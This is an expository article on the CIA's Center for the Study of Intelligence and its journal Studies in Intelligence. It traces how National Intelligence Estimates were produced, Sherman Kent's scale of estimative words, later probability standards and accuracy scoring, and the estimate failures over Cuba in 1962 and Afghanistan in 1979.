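# The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence and Its Journal on Forecasting

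## The Center, its journal and the estimates they study

The Center for the Study of Intelligence is the in-house research and history unit of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which set it up in 1974. The Center runs the CIA's museum and publishes books, monographs, documentary films and *Studies in Intelligence* (*Studies*), a quarterly journal that the CIA started in 1955 for people who work in American intelligence. Much of this output is history. A smaller part, which should interest students of forecasting, deals with how analysts judge things they cannot observe, including what will happen next. Sherman Kent used the journal to argue for assigning fixed odds to words such as "probable", the Center published Richards Heuer's book on the psychology of analysts, and recent contributors have written about AI as an aid to analysis. Most of these authors had made such judgments professionally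 for readers who had to act on them.

### How an estimate came about

By forecasts, these writers mostly meant National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the US intelligence agencies' formal, agreed judgment on a foreign question, written for senior officials. The first program of NIEs, in October 1950, had eleven subjects, including Indochina, Iran, Yugoslavia, and Soviet capabilities and intentions.

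After the CIA's first analytical office failed to foresee the North Korean invasion of the South in June 1950, President Truman brought in General Walter Bedell Smith as Director of Central Intelligence, the official who then headed both the CIA and the wider group of intelligence agencies. Smith broke up the old office and created the Office of National Estimates solely to produce NIEs. The Board of National Estimates led the new office and at first had nine members, including a general, an admiral, a Boston lawyer and several professors. Board members had no administrative duties, and some 25 to 30 analysts worked under them. The office produced more than 1,500 estimates in 23 years.

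Kent chaired the Board for most of that time and gave the fullest description of the procedure. In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (Kent, 1994), he recounts that an estimate began with a request, often from the staff of the National Security Council or from the State or Defense Department. The Office then drew up "terms of reference", a paper that fixed the subject and the period and listed the questions to answer, whether or not anyone had the facts to answer them. The agencies replied with written contributions, such as the State Department's on politics and the military services' on the forces they knew best. The Office's regional staff wrote a draft from these contributions, and the Board reworked it. Representatives of the agencies then went through the text paragraph by paragraph with a Board member, which took a long time. The chiefs of the agencies, meeting under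 the Director as the Intelligence Advisory Committee (from 1958 the United States Intelligence Board), made the final decision.

An average estimate took six to eight weeks, and the big papers on Soviet forces often took six to eight months. In a crisis the Office could skip nearly every step. On the night of November 5, 1956, after Moscow had sent threatening notes to Britain and France over Suez, a Board member drafted an estimate of Soviet and Chinese intentions in about half an hour, and the committee cleared it around midnight.

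The estimate legally belonged to the Director. The agency chiefs could argue with him but could not outvote him, and he could not make them concur. A chief who still disagreed recorded his own view in a footnote. Kent considered these dissents indispensable. He thought that controversial estimates would have been reduced to platitudes if everyone had had to accept one text, and that the agencies would have rebelled if the Director had simply imposed his view. The footnotes also let later readers compare both the main prediction and its rival with events. In the late 1950s, the Board and its staff expected the Soviet Union to enlarge its force of jet heavy bombers only modestly, while Air Force intelligence predicted a large expansion. Kent noted that the Air Force wanted a large fleet of B-52s at the time. But he did not attribute all such dissents to budgets. Officers who had spent their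 careers in a service, he wrote, could hardly separate its strength from the safety of the country.

Reaching agreement also made an estimate's evidence harder to trace. *An Intel Role Footnote*, published in *Studies*, complained that most contributions reached the negotiating table without naming the reports behind them, and that some were based on other contributions from lower down. By the time the agencies had settled on a hedged phrase, it could be far removed from the original evidence. This is a serious defect in a forecast, because a reader who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether cautious wording reflects thin information or a compromise between departments.

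Policymakers also criticized the estimates. The historian Giordana Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, traces the dispute through the estimates of Soviet nuclear forces, especially those on the SS-9, a large new missile. The Office judged in both 1968 and 1969 that the SS-9 did not carry several independently targeted warheads. The Defense Department insisted that it did or soon would, and the Nixon administration had a strong reason to prefer that answer because it wanted to justify a missile-defense system. But some of the criticism was about method. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected that the push for consensus hid alternative views, and he asked that new estimates be compared with earlier ones so that readers would know about past over- and underestimates. The Board's last chairman, John Huizenga, resisted giving policymakers any formal say because he feared that they would distort the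 estimates for their own purposes.

William Colby, the new Director, abolished the Office in 1973 and replaced it with a system of National Intelligence Officers. Pulcini suggests that he may have done so to preempt a harsher reorganization by the White House. NIEs survived, and the National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now produces them. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes steps for producing an NIE that would have been familiar to Kent: terms of reference, a draft, coordination among the agencies and formal consideration by their heads.

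### From Kent's memo to the Center

Kent was a historian of nineteenth-century French elections who taught at Yale. He spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, and in 1949 published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, which became a standard text. He joined the CIA in late 1950 as deputy to the Harvard historian William Langer, took over the Board from him in 1952 and stayed until the end of 1967. His worst moment came in September 1962, when the Board he chaired judged in an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Reconnaissance photographs showed the missiles a month later. Kent later analyzed the error in *Studies*.

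Peter Usowski (2023), in *Becoming a Learning Organization*, traces the journal to a December 1953 memo in which Kent proposed an "Institute for Advanced Study of Intelligence" and a periodical on the theory and techniques of the trade. CIA leaders showed little interest in the institute but asked him to say more about the periodical. The first issue appeared in September 1955 and held only two pieces. One was Kent's essay, which argued that intelligence had become a profession without acquiring a literature, so its practitioners had no written experience to pass on. The other was the editors' explanation of how they meant to fill the gap. Two more thin issues followed, then a sixteen-month break. *Studies* did not become a regular quarterly until the fall of 1957.

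The institute came much later. In April 1973 James Schlesinger, who was briefly Director before Colby, told senior managers that people outside the CIA were doing more thinking about the intelligence process than people inside it, and that he wanted this to change. A headquarters notice of July 22, 1974 announced the Center. Usowski regards it as Kent's institute, 21 years late. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited Kent's essays, wrote that the institute "was never founded", although he also credited Kent with inspiring the Center. The two men may have been judging the Center by different standards. Kent had imagined a body of scholars whose job would be to write, modeled on the Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton. The Center began with staff from the CIA's training office and officers on temporary fellowships.

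The Center nearly did not last. By early 1977 it was short of good topics and of able people willing to spend time there, and a review that year found that managers across the agency no longer felt any stake in it. Stansfield Turner, then Director, gave it a new charter in 1978 that included providing a forum for informed dissent, and he endorsed a proposal to put *Studies* under its management. But recruitment stayed poor, and in September 1981 the deputy director, Bobby Inman, gave the Center one last chance. He approved another charter early in 1982, and according to Usowski nobody has seriously raised the question of closing the Center since.

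After that the Center grew by taking on other work. The CIA's History Staff, which had existed in one form or another since 1951, moved into the Center in January 1991. In December 2006 CIA Director Michael Hayden made it the agency's center for "lessons learned". Its teams watch an operation or activity where they can, interview the participants, collect the documents and write up what went well and what went badly. They rarely make recommendations because the Center has no authority to enforce them.

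In 2010 the Center began looking ahead, with a study of the trends in technology, business and society that intelligence officers would face over the next three to five years. A standing Emerging Trends Program soon followed, and its staff have written on subjects including artificial intelligence, synthetic media and pervasive technical surveillance. This work is the closest the Center comes to making its own forecasts. Usowski, who directed the Center for most of the period from 2011 to early 2023, calls the collection impressive but gives no figures on how many of the expected changes happened, or when.

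### How far to trust the journal

The editorial board of *Studies* reads and debates each submission, often after consulting specialists, and makes the final decision on what to publish. Reference works often call the journal peer-reviewed, but Usowski, who also chaired the board, says plainly that it is not, at least in the academic sense. Under a rule dating from 1957, the board accepts an article if in its opinion the article contributes to the literature of intelligence. No Director can order the board to publish or reject an article. The board once consisted entirely of CIA officials, but it now includes members from several other agencies, and the Center's director chairs it. Every article carries a notice that the views are the author's and do not represent the CIA or the government.

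So the journal is independent of the CIA's official line, but it relies heavily on CIA authors. In the decade before Usowski wrote, 217 authors contributed. Those from the CIA supplied almost 60 percent of the articles, those from other intelligence agencies 23 percent, and outsiders 17 percent. Pen names make it harder to weigh an author's experience. Nicholas Dujmovic (2005), in *Fifty Years of Studies in Intelligence*, went through every issue and found that more than 15 percent of the articles had appeared under pen names. One prolific contributor used thirteen different names.

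Some of the frankest judgments on the journal come from inside the agency. Steury thought that *Studies* had depended too heavily on overworked officers to reach the consistent scholarly standard Kent had hoped for. Dujmovic, a member of the board, quoted a 1996 article that imagined an inevitable intelligence failure in 2001, alongside a 1985 forecast that the Soviet Union would face no genuine systemic crisis before 2000. He guessed that the back issues probably contained at least one bad prediction for every good one. He had not counted, and the striking successes are not a measure of the contributors' foresight.

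This suggests that different kinds of article deserve different degrees of trust. A participant's account is often the best evidence available of how an office drafted an estimate or why a team missed a warning, though participants usually want to look good. When an author reports that a method improves analysis, the board's approval shows that experienced officers found the claim worth printing. Evidence that the method works has to come from the data in the article, and some articles have none.

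### What outsiders can read

For its first 37 years every issue of *Studies* was classified, even though many articles were not. From 1959 until 1992 the CIA also treated the journal's existence as information for officials only. The board published the first unclassified issue in 1992, and since 2007 it has published unclassified extracts from each quarterly issue. The agency delivered some 1,400 older articles and book reviews to the National Archives in 1997, and its website has about 600 pieces from 1955 to 2004. In July 2026, the newest extracts listed on the CIA's *Center for the Study of Intelligence* page were from June 2026.

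Part of the older collection is public because of Jeffrey Scudder, a computer specialist with more than two decades in the intelligence agencies. While working in the CIA division that prepared historical records for release, he found three collections totaling over 10,000 pages, including many *Studies* articles. He said they had been ready for release for a decade, but a dispute between CIA departments had held them up. Although CIA employees very rarely use the Freedom of Information Act, which is open to any citizen, he filed three requests under it in December 2010 for electronic copies of nearly 2,000 articles.

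The Washington Post reported in July 2014 that the FBI had raided Scudder's house and seized his family's computers, and that he had lost his job and his security clearance. Scudder told the paper that he had agreed to retire after hearing that he might otherwise forfeit much of his pension. In personnel files that the paper obtained, the CIA accused him of having classified material on his home computer. The FBI's investigation led to no criminal charges, and the CIA declined to comment.

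Scudder had meanwhile sued, and by February 2014 had narrowed his request to 419 articles. The two sides fought over whether the CIA had to supply electronic copies, until the agency agreed to post the releasable articles on its website. In September 2014 it released 249 of them, in full or in part. Scudder continued to contest 167 articles that the CIA had withheld entirely and its deletions in ten others. He argued that reviewers had already cleared 133 of the requested articles for release as unclassified. In May 2017 Chief Judge Beryl Howell of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the agency in *Scudder v. Central Intelligence Agency*, relying partly on sealed declarations that Scudder could not see. The public archive therefore remains a selection, and the CIA, which employed most of the authors, decides which older articles to release.

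## Putting odds into words and scoring them

In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates issued NIE 29-51, on the probability of an invasion of Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the Board had meant. Kent answered that his own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the Board. One member had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the others were in between.

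Kent told this story in his 1964 paper *Words of Estimative Probability*. The misunderstanding with the State Department had bothered him less than the one inside the Board, whose members had worked on the sentence together and approved it. At the time of the misunderstanding, the Office had been producing estimates for five months, and he wondered how many of them had wording that the members had agreed on but understood differently.

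### Kent's chart

Kent worked on the problem with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but soon gave up because the evidence behind an estimate rarely justified such fine distinctions, and a reader could not have recovered them from the words. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades of likelihood between impossibility and certainty.

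| Phrase | Chance of the event | Margin | Resulting band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | none | 100% |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | none | 0% |

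The bands leave gaps, so an analyst who gives an event a 15 or 62 percent chance has no phrase for it. Kent was also inconsistent. He treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the chart put at 30 percent, but told readers it meant about one chance in four. A more serious problem, which he admitted in a footnote, is that a reader who sees "unlikely" will probably dismiss a 30 percent chance of something dangerous, even though it deserves attention. The only remedy he offered was to use more words.

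The chart has no row for "possible". Kent and Foster kept the word for things that were neither certain nor impossible and for which the evidence gave no odds. A bare "possible" would then alert the reader to plan for the contingency. So their first rule was that "possible" takes no modifier. In "serious possibility", the adjective hints at odds without giving them, so each reader supplies his own. Kent objected to "just possible", "distinct possibility" and "may well" for the same reason. The rule's drawback is that a bare "possible" covers everything from 1 to 99 percent, so almost no later event could prove it wrong.

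Some offices pasted the chart on their walls, and a few enthusiasts wanted it inside the back cover of every NIE, but it never appeared there. Kent mostly blamed colleagues he called "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases in which the evidence would not support "probably" but "possible" alone seemed too weak, a practice Kent called fudging.

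The poets' best argument was that probably as many poets read estimates as write them. Such readers will take "probable" to mean whatever they have always taken it to mean, so the writer's careful choice of word is wasted. Kent accepted the point and had no answer to it: "I am not reconciled; I deplore it."

The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Photo interpreters used "possible" roughly where Kent wanted "probable", and "probable" where he wanted "almost certain", so an official who read both kinds of paper would have had to interpret the same word differently in each.

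### What people took the words to mean

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, in the same issue of *Studies*, tested the poets' argument with survey answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 expressions, respondents chose a figure from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, or marked the expression as impossible to quantify. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20 percent said the expression couldn't be quantified.

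Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. "Probably" did so easily. "Possibly" failed, and so did the phrase from the Yugoslav estimate.

| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| Probably | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| Possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
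| Serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

The 50 percent figure for "possibly" is partly an artifact, because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. Someone who agreed with Kent that the word could mean anything from 10 to 90 percent was therefore counted as answering 50. Analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two separate peaks, which Wark read as a sign of clear differences about what a phrase means. Kent also seems to have set "probably not" too high, since most survey respondents put it near 20 percent.

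Wark's survey was informal. He could not rule out collusion within offices, and he suspected that people who disliked the whole idea had not replied. But of the 303 who did reply, only one thought that none of the expressions had a numerical equivalent. Later research supports his finding. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret such words, cites a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, in which the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz found broad agreement across populations on most words, with the notable exception of "possible".

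### The official scale

For decades the agencies had no common scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, but the practice did not spread. According to the government's National Intelligence University, the pressure to standardize came after the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which contained unexplained statements of confidence. A 2004 law required reviewers to check whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 made that a standard in 2007. Even so, the National Intelligence Council said that year that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

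The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) introduced the percentages in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the version of the directive that the Director signed in January of that year. Later amendments dealt with training and with the official who hears analysts' complaints, and did not change the scale. An archived list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes the directive, under a notice that all such policies are being reviewed.

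| Directive 203 | Permitted terms | Nearest band in Kent's chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | almost certainly not, 2–12% |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | none |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | probably not, 20–40% |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | chances about even, 40–60% |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | probable, 63–87% |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | none |
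| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | almost certain, 87–99% |

The directive closes the gaps in Kent's scale between 1 and 99 percent, but it also changes the odds that the words stand for. A 90 percent judgment was "almost certain" on Kent's scale and is "very likely" under the directive. Kent listed "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", while the directive puts it one band lower. Anyone comparing an old estimate with a new one has to know which scale, if any, the drafters of each used.

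The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which depends on how good the grounds for the judgment are. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The directive therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

Analysts do not always use the likelihood terms. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) points to the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election. The assessment came with a glossary of fourteen probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them, only "high confidence" and "moderate confidence". In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls writing and editing thousands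 of assessments, of which only a tiny share followed the directive's scale. The writer would cut the scale to four bands, arguing that nobody can judge human behavior to within five percentage points. That criticism fits only the two end bands; "likely" and "unlikely", for example, are each 25 points wide.

### Do readers follow a scale?

Kent guessed at what his words conveyed, and the agencies that later drew up scales mostly did the same. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built a scale from data instead. They had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rate how well each percentage, in steps of ten, matched each of eight phrases, and drew the boundaries where one phrase began to fit better than its neighbor. Then they compared several scales with the judgments of 27 British analysts. On average, 79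 percent of those judgments fell within the new scale's bands, compared with 53 percent for the official American scale and 56 percent for the one used by Britain's Defence Intelligence.

The American scale did worst at the ends, where its bands are narrowest. On average, the British analysts thought "remote chance" best described a probability of about 17 percent, but the directive allows it for 5 percent at most. The mismatch matters because warnings of rare disasters depend on those words.

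These analysts relied on their own sense of the words, but Ho and colleagues also studied people who had a scale to consult. Members of the public in Britain and Australia read sentences from a report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with access to the panel's table converting phrases into percentages. Only 27 percent of the British estimates and 25 percent of the Australian ones fell within the panel's ranges. The poets were largely right about readers, and a glossary inside the back cover would probably not have made the Yugoslav estimate clear. The researchers recommend putting the number next to the word so that readers don't have to look it up.

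Numbers also keep information that words lose. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Participants had given exact percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded these percentages to match what words can convey: two levels for verbs such as "we judge", three for confidence levels, and seven for a scale like the directive's. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the result did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons. The study measured only the information lost when the writer rounds. Readers lose more if they misjudge the word, as President Kennedy did before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. His military chiefs privately gave the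 plan about a 30 percent chance but wrote to him that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement.

### The validity studies

The estimators tried to check their judgments long before they had agreed on any odds. In April 1955 the Intelligence Advisory Committee decided that agencies should review each estimate for accuracy, usually after six months to a year. The Office and the agencies completed about 150 of these reviews, called validity studies, by 1962. The studies were typically one or two pages long and gave no percentages, and no common standard for calling a judgment right or wrong has been found. Most concluded that the estimate had been substantially correct.

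In 1956 the estimators gave a settlement in Algeria within twelve months a "somewhat better than even chance." No settlement came, and the reviewers called the judgment incorrect in their validity study. But events given a 55 percent chance, for example, should fail to happen almost half the time. The reviewers gave useful reasons for the misreading of France, but the outcome alone could not show that the odds were wrong.

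In 1958 Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, reviewed all the estimates on the Soviet Union since 1950, more than 80 of them. He found hundreds of judgments, most of them sound, and three "truly serious" errors. The estimators had not foreseen how Soviet policy, especially foreign policy, would change after Stalin's death. They had given no hint of the upheavals in Eastern Europe in late 1956, and they had missed the Soviet move into the Middle East in late 1955. All three errors were political, and Smith attributed them to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. A percentage of correct judgments would have obscured this finding, because three errors among hundreds barely lower it.

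The committee let the program lapse, apparently in 1962. Kent later wrote that his office had been dismayed at not doing a more convincing job and relieved to see the program end.

### Smith's case against a tally

In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Smith explained why he had given up on calculating a batting average for the estimates. He reckoned that a full count would cover at least 25,000 judgments. Most were easy background statements that nobody had disputed, so a score of 95 percent would mean about as much as a major-league team's average against sandlot players. Counting only the important judgments would be more meaningful, but people would disagree about which ones to include.

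Many judgments could not be checked. If analysts predict how China will react to an American move and Washington never makes it, nobody learns whether they were right. An estimate can also change the policy it was written to inform and so prevent the event it predicted. Other judgments turn out half right. If analysts forecast 500 missiles and the Soviets build 510, few would call that an error, but nobody can say exactly how far off a forecast must be to count as wrong.

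Smith also considered how to score an estimate that said an event would "probably" happen when it did not. He took the word to mean a 60 or 65 percent chance, so by one reckoning the estimate was perhaps 60 percent wrong. But if the event had never had any real chance, the estimate was entirely wrong, and if it had a 60 percent chance and something then prevented it, the estimate was entirely right. Readers ignored these distinctions, he added, and simply called the estimate wrong, as they had after the Cuban estimate of 1962. Smith, Kent's deputy for fourteen years, was summarizing Kent's rules, but Kent's figure for "probable" was 75 percent, and Smith's was at the bottom edge of Kent's range.

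Although Smith doubted that any tally could settle the matter, he offered a partial one in reply to Senator Thomas Dodd, who had charged that the agencies usually underestimated Soviet arms. Smith listed the most important Soviet weapons and the dates by which NIEs had expected them. He concluded that the NIEs had forecast every one, usually with dates that were too early. His list includes exceptions, such as a 1954 estimate that an intercontinental missile would be ready for production around 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. The missile entered service in 1960. Several entries give only a year by which the Soviets "could" have a weapon, which commits the estimator to very little. Smith conceded that estimates of missile numbers were too high for around 1961 and far too low in the later 1960s.

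By the time the Center examined this record, the debate had shifted to the effects of the estimates. Helene Boatner, who ran the CIA's product evaluation staff, suggested in *Studies* in 1984 that the exaggerated missile estimates of the late 1950s had helped cause an American buildup, and that the Soviets had responded by speeding up their own. Across the whole series of estimates, forecasts of weapons and economic growth were more accurate than forecasts of politics, and forecasts two or three years ahead were more accurate than those ten years ahead.

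### How to score a "probably"

A scorer can avoid Smith's puzzle over whether a single "probably" was right by measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, across many forecasts. If an analyst gave 100 events a 75 percent chance each and about 75 of them happened, the analyst was well calibrated, and the 25 or so that did not happen are part of the evidence for it.

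The Brier score turns this into arithmetic for each forecast. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability, and square the result. The average over many forecasts is the score, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A 75 percent forecast scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if the event happens and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it does not. The penalty for a "probably" is therefore nine times larger when the event does not happen, but still below the maximum of 1. Over 100 events of which 75 happen, the average score is 0.1875. An analyst who gave every event 95 percent would average 0.2275, and one who gave every event 50 percent would average 0.25. Because lower scores are better, analysts can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

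No one attacked Yugoslavia in 1951, so Kent's 65 percent would have scored 0.4225 and his most skeptical colleague's 20 percent only 0.04. One event is too few to show which of them judged better, though a few dozen might have been enough. "Serious possibility" could not be scored because it has no numerical value.

The same arithmetic shows why coarse words reduce accuracy. Suppose half of the events an analyst forecasts have a true chance of 60 percent and half 80 percent, and the analyst can tell them apart. Exact forecasts would score 0.20 on average. If the analyst calls them all "likely" and that is scored as 70 percent, the average rises to 0.21.

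A good forecaster has to be calibrated and also has to discriminate, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If it rains on 40 percent of days, a forecaster who says "40 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which days are more likely to be wet. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

### The Canadian audits

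In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, something Smith had thought impossible. The unit's analysts attached numbers to their phrases, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Mandel and Barnes picked out the forecasts in reports from 2005 to 2011 and had subject experts establish what had happened.

The mean Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting every event at the overall rate at which the predicted events occurred would have scored 0.240. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts correctly judged whether an event was more or less likely than not to happen. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had stated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The researchers could correct much of this by moving the stated odds further from 50 percent,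 so that 75 percent became 90. But they fitted the correction to the same forecasts they tested it on, and it also turned 90 percent into certainty, which few intelligence chiefs would want to endorse.

Smith's objections still hold, but less strongly. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Roughly 16 percent of forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" and "might". Vague writing made part of the record impossible to check, but it did not hide very poor accuracy. The score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included the unclear outcomes with partial or neutral values, and to 0.097 when they added the unnumbered forecasts at 50 percent each.

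The charge that the questions were too easy is harder to dismiss. The analysts discriminated well even on forecasts that experts had rated as hard, though somewhat less well than on easier ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a larger follow-up by the same researchers, tested the charge. Of its 3,622 initial forecasts, 2,013 could be coded, and it found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good results. Skill was as high among the reports' key judgments as among forecasts in general.

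Mandel and Barnes had also compared the Canadian analysts favorably with the political experts whom Philip Tetlock had tested in earlier work. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but warned of "apple-orange comparisons". The warning is fair, because the Canadian analysts were scored on statements they had chosen to put in their reports, whereas tournament organizers set the questions. An analyst writing a report can leave out a question that seems hopeless. The audits also did not deal with forecasts that prove wrong because they led to a change in policy, which is probably a bigger problem in Washington than in Ottawa.

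Few agencies have followed the Canadian example. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organizations do not track, and so do not know, how accurate they are. The CIA may be an exception. Michael Morell, its former acting director, has said that the agency tracks its accuracy and that its results look like baseball fielding percentages rather than batting averages. Major-league fielders handle well over nine chances in ten without an error, largely because most balls hit to them are routine.

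## Why estimates fail and how analysts have tried to correct them

Scores can show how often analysts are wrong but rarely why. To find out why, the Center's authors have mostly examined individual failures in detail. They have returned several times to Kent's own failure, the September 19, 1962 estimate on Soviet arms in Cuba.

### The Cuba estimate

That summer the Soviet Union was sharply increasing its shipments of military supplies to Cuba. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the agencies judged that Moscow mainly wanted to keep the United States from overthrowing Fidel Castro's government. They thought the Soviets might later be tempted to add light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles. They also thought medium- and intermediate-range missiles would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but considered deploying them in Cuba incompatible with Soviet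 practice and policy. Their conclusions gave no odds, though Kent later quoted the judgment as "highly unlikely". On October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, admitted that his office had reached the wrong conclusion but denied that it had mishandled the evidence. Observers on the ground had supplied more than a thousand items of information in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have pointed to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made the analysts reconsider, but that none of those two or three had arrived by September 19. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, dates the first credible report to September 21. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong.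 Kent argued that even a revision in early October should only have softened "highly unlikely" and noted a new uncertainty.

Without direct evidence, the estimators had reasoned from precedent. The Soviets had been cautious in earlier crises, and Moscow must have known how furious Americans were about a Communist government in Cuba. Putting missiles there would therefore be a huge mistake, and Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

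Kent himself pointed out a gap in this defense. The estimators believed that the Soviets were trying to deter an invasion, but they did not go on to argue that Moscow might see long-range missiles as an even better deterrent. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply to Kent in *Studies*, Michael Douglas Smith (2007) says that Khrushchev saw them this way and expected that the United States would not dare to act once they were operational. Smith also criticizes the estimators for never testing their assumption that Moscow understood American anger. Kent knew that analysts should try to see the world as an adversary does and thought his experts had done so, but Smith thinks they had imagined a Russian speaker who reasoned like a Western decision-maker.

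One senior official, Director of Central Intelligence John McCone, did expect the missiles, and he had told a National Security Council group so on August 10. He was abroad when the Board finished its work, and on September 20 he cabled a warning about the last sentence of its conclusions. In the cable, which appears in the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, he argued that a Cuban base would give Moscow a valuable bargaining position, for which it "might take an unexpected risk". Historians disagree about how much credit he deserves. Some participants said he argued his case badly, and one scholarly study found no general lesson in it. In February 1963 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rated the agencies' work before October 14 as poor.

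The estimate can be faulted more for its reasoning than for its outcome, because it relied on a belief about Soviet thinking that nobody had checked.

### Afghanistan and other surprises

Unlike Kent, the analysts who followed Afghanistan in 1979 could not say that the important reports came too late. Douglas MacEachin's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* compares what they saw with what they expected. MacEachin was one of the officials responsible for warning in 1979 and ran the CIA's analytical directorate in the mid-1990s.

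In a joint memorandum of September 28, 1979, the agencies doubted that Moscow would send combat units to save Afghanistan's Communist government. If it did, they thought it would most likely send a limited force, from a few battalions to about one airborne division. The alternative they considered was a huge operation that would need far more than the four divisions stationed in the Soviet district next to Afghanistan. The Soviets invaded with about 30,000 troops, a force between the two in size and in a range the agencies had practically ruled out.

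Yet the agencies had watched the Soviet force assemble. The two Soviet divisions nearest the border began raising their readiness in March and were partly mobilized by late November. Around December 10 the agencies discovered a motorized rifle battalion with antiaircraft guns at Bagram air base, near Kabul. At a meeting the next day, most analysts thought the battalion was there to protect Soviet personnel or cover their evacuation. A few pointed out that only the Afghan air force had aircraft that could threaten Soviet troops, so the guns might mean Moscow was preparing to fight part of the army it was supposedly helping. On December 25, with a huge Soviet airlift under way, the daily reports still described a security mission. They first described a large-scale intervention on December 28, after Soviet troops had attacked the residence of the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, who died in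 the assault, and the two divisions had begun crossing the border.

MacEachin calls this trap the "model cage". Analysts who have a model of how events should unfold tend to explain away evidence that doesn't fit instead of questioning the model. The model was defensible in this case, and a joke went around the CIA that the analysts had got it right and the Soviets had got it wrong. Soviet records show that several top officials had raised the same objections to an invasion as the American analysts, and most professional military planners opposed it too. A small group that included the KGB chief and the defense minister pushed the decision through anyway.

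MacEachin had shared the general view, or at least reported it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period records that in August 1979 he told a superior that most analysts considered a large intervention the least desirable option for Moscow. The CIA's internal *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan* was more favorable to the agencies, saying that they had reported events professionally despite severe difficulties in collecting information. But MacEachin's chronology makes it hard to blame the failure on poor collection, so Afghanistan is better evidence than Cuba that a mindset can mislead analysts.

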